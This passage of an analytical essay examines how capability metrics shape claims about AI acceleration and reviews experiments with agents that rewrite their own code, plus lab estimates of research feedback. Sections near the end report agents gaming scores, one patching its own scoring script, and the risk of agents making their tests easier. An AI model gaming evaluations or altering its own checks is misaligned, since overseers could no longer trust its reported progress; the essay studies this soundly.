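All these growth rates depend on the numbers the capability metric assigns. Two researchers might agree on how systems rank in capability and still disagree about whether progress is speeding up.

Chess ratings show how this happens. Ord points out that an Elo rating, the usual measure of playing skill, is the logarithm of a more basic quantity called strength. A player three times as strong as its opponent has 3 to 1 odds of beating it, and every 400 Elo points multiply the odds by ten. If a program gains 40 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its strength grows by 26 per cent a year, reaching 10 times its starting level after ten years and 100 times after twenty. This weakens the earlier sceptical argument from computer chess, because on the strength scale play improved exponentially too.

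General measures of AI have the same ambiguity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. The best models' scores rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. When the scores are converted into METR time horizons, the same progress becomes exponential growth of about 7.6-fold a year.

### Which claims depend on the scale

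Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does. If one has a singularity, the other has one on the same date. For example, if capability is 1/(1 − t), with t in years, it is 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 and 1,000 after 0.999. Its natural logarithm is only 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9 at those times, but the logarithm also passes every finite level before the year ends.

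Other claims are more sensitive to the choice of scale. A score that goes from 100 to 110 to 121 compounds, with a gain ratio of 1.1, but its logarithm rises by the same amount each time, so the logarithm's gain ratio is 1. If capability A improves at a rate of A log A, its proportional growth rate keeps rising, while the proportional growth rate of log A is constant.

The table shows which claims still hold after someone rescales a set of positive scores.

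| Claim | Multiply by a constant | Add a constant | Raise to a positive power | Take the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a singularity | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Gains get larger | Holds | Holds | May change | May change |
| The growth rate rises | Holds | May change | Holds | May change |
| The metric is Lipschitz | Holds, with a new constant | Holds | May change | May change |

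Raising capability to a positive power m doesn't change whether its growth rate rises, because an elasticity of e becomes 1 + (e − 1)/m, which is on the same side of 1. For example, an elasticity of 1.2 becomes 1.1 if you square the scores and 1.4 if you take their square roots. Taking logarithms does move the threshold. If capability A improves at a rate of A^1.2, its elasticity is always 1.2, but the elasticity of ln A is 0.2 × ln A, which doesn't reach 1 until A is about 148.

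The linear cap on growth also depends on the scale. The earlier metric h²/4 isn't Lipschitz, but its square root, h/2, is Lipschitz with constant 0.5. If no self-modification moves h by more than 2 units, a system gains at most 1 per step on the square-root scale, so one that starts at 10 can reach at most 60 after 50 steps. On the original scale, that is a rise from 100 to 3,600, and the cap grows quadratically with the number of steps.

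Unfortunately, measurements can't settle whether there is a singularity, and the claims they can test may change with the scale.

### Jafari and colleagues' capability metric

Jafari and colleagues treat two metrics as equivalent if they differ only by a constant factor or an added constant. They also state that their feedback elasticity stays the same under any benchmark weights and any rescaling of the individual losses (measures of error).

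Adding a constant to every capability score changes the elasticity, whereas multiplying every score by a constant does not. Suppose a system has a capability of 10 and an elasticity of 1.2, so that a 1 per cent rise in capability, to 10.1, speeds up improvement by 1.2 per cent. If we subtract 5 from every score, the same step goes from 5 to 5.1, a rise of 2 per cent, but improvement still speeds up by only 1.2 per cent. The system is the same, but its elasticity is now 0.6, which is below the threshold.

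If progress is speeding up on one benchmark and slowing down on another, the weight given to each determines which trend dominates the total.

The effect of subtracting 5 fades as capability grows. The new elasticity reaches 1 when the original score is 30, and approaches 1.2 as the score rises further. Jafari and colleagues are therefore right that an added constant can't create or remove a singularity, but the constant can change the result of the statistical test they propose for real data.

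This is a practical problem because their own metric sets capability to zero on a reference date. If improvement is under way on that date and its rate changes smoothly with capability, the elasticity on that date is zero, however strong the feedback is. Choosing a later reference date subtracts a constant from every score, so two teams with the same data could get different elasticities just by choosing different dates.

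The metric also has a maximum. It is the weighted average, over a set of benchmarks, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which each loss has fallen since the reference date. Suppose the only benchmark has an error rate that starts at 20 per cent and can't fall below 2 per cent, perhaps because some of the questions have no clear answer. Capability is 0.69 when the error rate has halved to 10 per cent, 1.39 at 5 per cent and 2.30 at the floor. Because capability can't rise above 2.30, it can't become infinite, and no system can meet the condition for a singularity at every level above its starting point.

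Jafari and colleagues also let the floor be an accepted figure, which a system might beat. Capability could then become infinite, but only if the system made no errors on at least one benchmark.

They also count it as a singularity when improvement becomes infinitely fast at a finite level of capability. This could happen on a scale with a maximum, but rescaling can remove it. For example, if capability at time t is A = 1 − √(1 − t), it reaches 1 at infinite speed when t = 1. On the scale 2A − A², which ranks all the system's states in the same order, the same history equals t and rises at a constant speed.

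### Singularities of measurement

Ord borrows a distinction from physics, calling a singularity in AI a "coordinate singularity" if it comes from the choice of measure and an "essential singularity" if it doesn't. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained both kinds. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the event horizon came from the choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre remained whatever coordinates they used.

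Ord's first example is mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system gets 10 per cent of its tasks wrong, and this error rate falls by 1 percentage point a month. On average, it makes a mistake every 10 tasks at first, every 20 after five months and every 100 after nine. After ten months it makes none, so the measure is infinite. The measure grows at a rate proportional to its own square, which is an elasticity of 2, far above the threshold. Yet the share of tasks the system gets right has only risen steadily from 90 to 100 per cent.

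METR's time horizon can become infinite in a similar way. Ord takes an infinite horizon to mean that a system is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, however long they are. The system might still be bad at learning from few examples or coming up with original ideas, because the test doesn't cover those skills.

In fact, a 50 per cent horizon can be infinite without perfect reliability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve for each AI as

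log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length).

Suppose task length is in minutes and α = 2, so the AI succeeds at 88 per cent of one-minute tasks. With β = 0.5, its horizon is 16 minutes. With β = 0.2 it is 17 hours, and with β = 0.1 it is about two years, although the AI is no better at one-minute tasks. If β fell to zero, its horizon would be infinite. The AI would then be extremely useful, but it would still fail about one in eight tasks of any length.

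In practice, the tests reach their limit long before that. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR (2026) also warns that the horizon measures human working time, not how long an AI can work independently.

Equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and estimated how difficult each task is for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but it rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models improved at a steady pace on the difficulty scale, their horizons would grow quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then more slowly.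 Someone tracking only the horizon could mistake the rapid growth for a burst of self-improvement.

### Choosing a scale

One way to avoid these problems is to measure efficiency at a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues note that training a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had become 700 times more efficient by 2026. Doubling efficiency means halving the compute needed, so efficiency has a natural zero and nobody can shift the scale by adding a constant.

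The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on the level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones. Over seven years, those rates compound to 17-fold and 610-fold. Efficiency is also a poor guide to what a system could do at a higher level. Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might not help much in areas where no automatic check can tell good answers from bad ones.

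Burtsev's logarithmic coordinate x tracks the cost of research tasks at fixed quality and fixed prices. It covers more than one kind of task and includes the cost of running the system, but it can't easily include new abilities. If no system could do a task at any price on the starting date, the starting cost is infinite, and so is the improvement once a system can do it. Burtsev calls x a "local coordinate" and not a universal measure of intelligence.

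The logarithm also affects the reproduction number, R. In the earlier example, with a realised gain of 1.6 and a hardening rate of 2, R is 0.8. If you measure the cost ratio itself instead of its logarithm, and ignore the delay, the hardening rate falls by 1 and R becomes 1.6. Both values are correct, because a laboratory's lead can shrink in percentage terms while it grows in absolute terms, as when scores of 110 and 100 become 216 and 200. Burtsev's scale puts the threshold where the percentage lead starts to grow, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1 for the cost ratio.

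The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, covers far more skills. Its zero and the size of its points are arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, Epoch set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

This choice matters if the question is whether the index's percentage growth rate rises. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 1 per cent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points. Each point is a smaller percentage of a higher score, so at 150 points the growth rate rises only if the total elasticity of efficiency exceeds 1 + 6.5/150, or about 1.04. If Epoch had put GPT-5 at 15 points instead of 150 and kept the points the same size, the threshold would be about 1.43.

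Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by defining capability as the exponential of the index. Moving the index's zero then multiplies capability by a constant, and changing the size of its points raises capability to a power. Neither change moves the threshold for a rising growth rate. But the resulting scale is hard to take literally, because it makes GPT-5 e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

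A single index also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that involves images, than their overall scores predicted. The method also leaves out speed and price, both of which matter for AI that does research. Repeating an analysis on other scales is a sensible precaution. *Frontier Lag* rechecked two results on two alternative scales, and neither changed direction. However, a change of scale can more easily alter the shape of a curve than the direction of a result.

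The last option is to skip measuring capability and measure only how much improvements in AI speed up research. In the earlier example of Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, the feedback is the effect of efficiency on capability times the effect of capability on research, or 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. If you square the capability scores, the first number doubles to 1.5 and the second halves to 0.2, so the product is still 0.3. Any smooth rescaling that keeps the systems in the same order cancels out like this.

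This seems to me the best basis for testing whether the loop has crossed a threshold. It still needs a scale for research output, usually efficiency, so it has the same problems of choosing a performance level. It also leaves out what AI can do outside research. A model that doubled the pace of algorithmic progress would get the same result whether or not it could also design a pathogen, so safety decisions would need separate tests of dangerous abilities.

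## Experiments with agents that rewrite themselves

The most direct way to look for compounding is to give an agent and an improved version of it the same budget and the same program to work on, and see which one improves the program more. If the improved agent does, its earlier gains have made it a better improver. A rising benchmark score can't show this, because the original agent might have found the later improvements just as quickly.

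An agent's measured gain depends on which program it is asked to improve. Suppose an agent scores 40 points and raises itself to 50. With the same budget, the new agent raises itself only to 54, so the second gain is 0.4 times the first. But when the new agent works on the original 40-point program, it raises it to 52, two points more than the original agent did. The new agent is better at making improvements, but the loop is still slowing down because improvements are harder to find at 50 points than at 40. Starting both agents from the same program measures only the feedback, which is how much better the new agent is at making improvements. Letting each agent improve itself also includes the rising difficulty, and a claim about a threshold has to account for both effects.

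### Switching self-improvement off

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues built the Self-Taught Optimizer, a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of any code it is given and keeps the best one. They ran it on its own code and scored each new version by how well it improved other programs, which is close to the equal-budget test. Later versions were better than the original at improving programs when the model was GPT-4, but got worse on average with the weaker GPT-3.5.

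Most later systems score an agent on ordinary programming tasks instead. The best known is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaces proofs with tests. It starts with a simple agent, made of a frozen language model and two tools, and keeps an archive of every later version that can still edit code. In each iteration, an agent from the archive reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. Selection favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be chosen.

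After 80 iterations over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues then switched self-improvement off by having the original agent make all the modifications, for the same number of iterations. The best results were 39 per cent on SWE-bench and 28 per cent on Polyglot. The fixed improver therefore produced about three-fifths of the gain, and the remaining two-fifths is evidence of feedback. Part of that remainder probably came from producing fewer broken agents. On SWE-bench, 51 per cent of new agents could still edit code in the full run, compared with 33 per cent when the improver stayed fixed.

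The Polyglot gap is only five tasks out of 50. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck in a single run is unlikely to explain all of it. A bigger problem is that the run with evolving agents may have used far more computing power. Both runs had 80 iterations, but some of the evolved agents attempt a task several times and use another model to pick the best answer.

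In another ablation, the system always modified its highest-scoring agent. It reached 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench, barely better than with self-improvement switched off. Keeping lower-scoring agents as starting points mattered about as much as having a better improver.

### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

Choosing parents by their benchmark scores assumes that agents that program well are also good at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a system they first released in October 2025. For two earlier systems, they measured how well the scores used to choose parents predicted the best score any descendant later reached. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, so an agent's own score explained at most a fifth of the variation in its descendants' best scores.

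The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent passes 5 tests out of 10, and its two offspring pass 2 each. Another agent passes 4, and its offspring pass 6 and 7. The first family has passed 9 tests out of 30 and the second 17, so the second is more likely to be chosen for the next modification, even though its original agent scored lower. The pooled estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after adjustments to keep that score from influencing the estimate.

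A family's score still doesn't measure how good its founder is at making improvements. Offspring inherit most of their code, so a strong agent can have strong offspring without improving that code.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that another early system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, improved its score from 17 to 53 per cent on a subset of SWE-bench. In the comparison by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, it reached 50 per cent on SWE-bench before running into repeated errors.

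*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the strongest successor in 2026 on these two benchmarks. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failed attempt before it edited itself. This system can also show the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task, which makes it easier to tell a general weakness from a one-off failure.

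The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Within each row, both systems started from the same agent and had the same number of task evaluations.

| Test | Start | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 800 evaluations | 40.0 | Darwin: 53.3 | Huxley: 56.7 |
| Polyglot, 800 evaluations | 20.3 | Darwin: 27.1 | Huxley: 30.5 |
| SWE-bench, 200 evaluations | 68.3 | Huxley: 73.3 | Mendel: 78.3 |
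| Polyglot, 200 evaluations | 50.8 | Huxley: 77.9 | Mendel: 93.2 |

Each test has about 60 tasks, so the Huxley system's lead over the Darwin system is two tasks in both rows. The Mendel system's lead on Polyglot is nine tasks, which is much harder to explain by chance.

These comparisons are between search methods that people designed, and the later method wins because people designed it better. None of them is the equal-budget test. Liu and colleagues also removed parts of their system one at a time, but they didn't report a run in which the original agent made all the edits. Their agents may have become better at improving agents, or a good search may have found good scaffolds while the agents' skill at making improvements stayed the same.

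### Two direct tests of the improver

The Darwin system can't rewrite the step that tells an agent what to change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable too. They let agents evolve for 100 iterations on two jobs, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. Then they froze the part of each evolved agent that makes improvements and gave it 50 iterations to build an agent for a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. For comparison, they gave the original improver the same starting agent and number of iterations.

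The task was new to the evolved improvers, but the graders they built had a median accuracy of 62 per cent over five runs. The original improver's median was zero, with a confidence interval reaching no higher than 13 per cent. This is the clearest pass of the equal-budget test in any of these experiments.

The size of the difference is misleading, though. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so one simple repair could account for much of the gain. In a longer comparison, the evolved agents and the original agent could all keep editing themselves for 200 iterations. Runs that started from the evolved agents reached 64 per cent and those from the original agent reached 61 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved agents had already used 100 iterations on the earlier jobs. This looks more like a head start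 than a lasting increase in the rate of improvement, although it may also be hard to improve graders much beyond these levels. A grader designed by people scored 67 per cent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score. Each agent has a fixed dollar budget for each task, covering both the language model and the experiments, so a rewritten agent can't win by spending more. In an eight-day run, their system, AIDE², tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The best agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers had developed over two years.

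However, the improver never changed during that run. The engineers' agent proposed every rewrite, and none of the successive versions was used to propose the next. Seven improvements in a row show that there was room for improvement, but they can't show compounding.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an "ignition test". They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and set it to work on a copy of its own code, while the engineers' agent worked on another copy. Each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The evolved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the other after about 40, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. More runs would have been too expensive.

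The test was also demanding, because it compared the evolved agent with the agent that had improved it rather than with its own much weaker ancestor. The evolved agent could draw and still be a far better improver than its ancestor. But a draw isn't evidence of ignition, because a loop never speeds up if each new agent is only as good at improving things as the agent that made it.

### When the score has a maximum

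Gains on a score with a maximum must eventually shrink, however many new changes become available to the agent. The set of changes the agent can reach is central to the "stationarity" result of Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues. If that set stays fixed, it may also cap the score well below 100 per cent.

Rewriting the scaffold can raise that lower ceiling. Suppose an agent can't get past 60 per cent with its present tools, and its gains have fallen to half a point per round. It then writes a tool that runs each test separately, which lets it check repairs it could only guess at before. The next round might add 6 points, and progress would then slow again as the agent approached a new ceiling of, say, 70 per cent. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that some final ceiling remains whatever the scaffold does, as long as the model's weights are frozen. This is reasonable for prompts and small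 tools. It is less reasonable for a scaffold that can train a second model, because a better model could then do the work while the original weights stayed frozen.

They conclude that safety checks should cover changes to the scaffold as well as to the model. Companies often reassess a system after a new training run, so they could miss a scaffold that rewrites itself between runs.

Adding more agents has limited benefits. Choosing the best answer from several agents can't exceed the best agent's ceiling, though it may reach that ceiling sooner. Going with the answer that most of the agents give could beat that ceiling, provided that their mistakes fall on different problems. In 30 sets of runs with two Claude models on 55 software problems, at least half of the sets failed on each of 23 problems, and all of them failed on some.

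Changing the tests has a different effect, because it changes the scale. Suppose an agent goes from 70 to 95 per cent on one benchmark, and its developers then switch to a harder one, where it goes from 20 to 50. The developers can't tell from these scores alone which gain is the larger improvement. They would have to run old and new agents on both benchmarks to put the gains on a common scale.

The risk is greater when the agent can change the tests, since it might make them easier. AIDE² shows that even a legitimate change can distort the measurement. One task's scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that fixed this. Some of the rise in the agent's grade may have come from this fix rather than from better research.

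A safer arrangement is to let one set of tests change while another stays fixed. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes one such system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent evolves with the coding agent but the full Polyglot test still follows the review. Such designs are rare. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the work they surveyed improves systems against a fixed evaluator, where gains have to level off.

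### What a plateau can show

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured shrinking gains in agents that revised their answers to problems rather than their own code. The agents had up to four attempts at each problem. For the stronger model, Claude Sonnet, the average gain in the share of tests passed fell from 0.156 after the first revision to 0.068 after the second and 0.029 after the third. For the weaker Claude Haiku, it fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033. Problems already solved counted as zero gain in later rounds, which may explain part of the decline.

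They also examined 401 sessions in which professional developers worked with AI. The amount of code changed tended to fall by roughly 23 per cent from one saved version to the next. But programmers who worked before AI tools existed showed the same pattern, with a fall of about 14 per cent. People usually make large changes first and small corrections later, so the slowdown isn't evidence of a limit specific to AI.

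Saturated benchmarks make the problem worse. The Mendel system gained 42.4 points on Polyglot and finished at 93.2 per cent. If it ran again for just as long, it could gain at most 6.8 more points, or 0.16 times the first gain, so any test of compounding on that benchmark would fail even if the agent had become a vastly better improver.

Gaming the score can make progress appear to continue after real ability has stopped rising. Srikanth and colleagues measured gaming by asking agents to speed up small pieces of code and then putting the results into real training programs. The original agent's reported gains were misleading in 55 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for the final agent, so self-modification doesn't always lead to more gaming. AIDE² accepted a rewrite only if it did better on data that the agent being rewritten couldn't see, which may have helped. Selection also inflates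 scores without gaming, because the highest score among many agents is partly due to luck. The Darwin system's top agent gained 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to select it, but only 16.5 on the full benchmark.

A plateau may also be specific to one combination of scaffold and model. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold's SWE-bench score barely changed, going from 20 to 19 per cent, while the evolved scaffold's score rose from 50 to 59.5 per cent. Better models can therefore make an old scaffold improvement more valuable, and an experiment that keeps the model fixed can't show this. The effect doesn't always occur, as the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot added only about one point when the team moved it to either of those two models.

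Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not yet run, an experiment to test whether scaffolds determine where an agent's performance plateaus. They would keep the model fixed and add abilities in steps: running tests, then searching code, then writing tools and saving them for later use. If they are right, each step that extends the agent's reach should raise the plateau, and only the last could make it rise during a run.

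Even a clear plateau in such an experiment would be little evidence about whether a loop that retrains the model is above its threshold. Frozen weights impose a ceiling that new weights can raise, so scaffold gains would be expected to level off in either case. A scaffold that kept improving would be more informative, because it would show that compounding doesn't need new weights.

### AlphaEvolve and a one per cent saving

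Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, used Gemini models to help speed up the training of their successors. It has the models propose changes to a program, runs automatic tests on each version and builds on the best ones. One of its discoveries made an important matrix multiplication routine in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

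The two percentages imply that the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5 per cent, so further speedups to the same routine would soon bring little benefit.

A 1 per cent saving is small compared with ordinary progress. If algorithms for the largest models become 2.5 times as efficient each year, as in the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers make an equivalent saving every four days. Spending the saving on more training would add about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. About 300 such savings would be needed to cover the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

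The feedback is smaller still. Even on the generous assumption that AlphaEvolve's next saving grows in proportion to the efficiency of Gemini's training, that saving would be 1.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent. After ten rounds, the savings would add up to about 10.5 percentage points, compared with 10 without feedback. The loop would compound, but too weakly for anyone to detect in practice.

The calculation covers one discovery, and a company that uses AI throughout its research may make hundreds. The size of a saving also doesn't determine how strongly it feeds back. To measure the feedback, Google would have to train two versions of Gemini, identical except that only one benefited from AlphaEvolve's savings, and give each the same budget to speed up the same code. This would require two full training runs, and the models would differ by only 0.065 points, too little to distinguish the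 effect from noise.

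## Estimates for AI research today

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put published figures into the elasticity condition. They concluded that the feedback in AI research is still too weak to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. They call the calculation very rough. Two of its three inputs come from measured trends, but the third, how much improvements in AI add to research, is based on a poll of Anthropic's staff.

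### Fifteen per cent per point

The calculation treats staff, AI agents and experiments as parts of one quantity, research effort. Growth accelerates if the product of three terms is above 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability.

In Jones's equation, the return to research is λ/β, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when effort rises by 1 per cent. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Staff numbers at the leading companies and the supply of AI chips also grew about threefold a year, so the return is about ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

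Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same increase they measured for 1 per cent more training compute. On their exponential scale, this is an elasticity of 6.5.

The remaining term must therefore be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra index point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. At exactly that rate, each point leads to one more, because a 15 per cent rise in effort eventually makes algorithms 15 per cent more efficient, which raises the next model's score by a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

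To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. There was then no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and in March 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, had quadrupled their output. Quadrupling over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. Each point then leads to only 0.56 of a further point, which is the reproduction number.

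### How the verdict moves

Changing one input at a time shows how fragile this result is.

| Change to the inputs | Reproduction number |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Staff output doubled instead of quadrupling | 0.28 |
| Output quadrupled, but staff are only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Output rose 12-fold over the same 16 points | 1.01 |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |
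| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year, and staff output doubled | 0.59 |

The third row is probably closer to the truth than the first. Much of research effort is computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase when staff become more productive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With that share, quadrupling staff output raises total research effort by only 59 per cent.

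The estimate of 10-fold yearly progress, also by Ho (2026), covers every stage of training, whereas the threefold estimate covers only pretraining. Another estimate for every stage is 3.5-fold. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so threefold progress in algorithms should raise the index by about 17 points a year, and 10-fold progress by about 25. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI has measured a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI has measured 16.4 on its own version since August 2025. The threefold estimate fits these measurements much better, unless training compute has almost stopped growing. Public estimates of training compute since 2024 are too uncertain to rule out a slowdown.

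The return to research could also have changed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than threefold, a return of 1 is too high. But the formula assumes steady progress. When progress is accelerating, it underestimates the return because efficiency hasn't yet caught up with the latest effort.

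An average over 16 points can also hide a recent crossing of the threshold. If staff output doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent per point, but the reproduction number would have risen from 0.38 to 1.13.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the middle term, using spending. Older research on the trade-off between better models and more of them implies that one index point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI gives the effect on research effort. To reach the threshold, that share would have to be about half if a point is worth 30 per cent more workers, and 100 per cent if it is worth 15. No company publishes the share, but it is probably rising fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving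 AI* (2026) put the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents at just over $600 a day in mid-August, at list prices. By October it was $2,400, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*.

### Trials, polls and trade-offs

METR has run two randomised trials of how AI tools affect programmers. In the first, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they regularly worked on, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They expected AI to save about 24 per cent of their time, according to eWeek's *Surprise*, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with it.

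The second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI cut task time by 18 per cent for ten developers from the first trial (95 per cent confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and by 4 per cent for the new recruits (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long a task had taken.

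Surveys give much larger effects. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers to three versions of the question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median for speed was 3 times. Speed can overstate value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a nonessential dashboard. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

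Anthropic's fourfold figure is the median answer of 130 research staff, and the company expects the true effect to be somewhat lower. Taken literally, the figure means that AI is as useful as making every technical employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers that very unlikely. METR (2026) had already found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. But the effect may well be more than twofold. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer implies at least a twofold effect under standard economic assumptions.

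By October 2026, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. This doesn't match the 12-fold row in the table, because the internal model presumably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The recent doubling is more informative. It would put the feedback above the threshold if the internal model is less than 4.5 points better than Mythos 5 or, if staff are a third of research effort, less than 1.5 points better. Frontier models gain 4.5 points in three to four months, so if the answers are taken at face value, Anthropic is somewhere near the threshold. But the answers came from quick Slack polls, and METR considers them very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

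OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents multiply the value of staff by about 1.7, which is within the range of METR's survey and far below 12. The choice was hypothetical, but it is a better question than asking people to estimate their own productivity, because they may judge a trade more soberly.

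### What the agents do

According to OpenAI's records, its agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day in October, up from 0.5 earlier in the year. If all that work multiplies a researcher's value by 1.7, eight hours of agent work are worth about an eighth of a researcher's day.

Part of the reason is that agents often fail. Between March and October, the share of tasks they completed alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that success depends heavily on the kind of work, and staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the agents improved.

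People still supply most of the ideas. iXBT reports that OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pretraining researchers had developed ideas jointly with an agent. Anthropic tested research judgement by taking 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asking Claude what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. In a repeat of the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

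### Can agents replace experiments?

If AI labour can't make up for a shortage of experiments, the middle term will shrink as the number of agents grows. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether it can, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution from how much the companies increased computing power per employee as chips got cheaper relative to staff.

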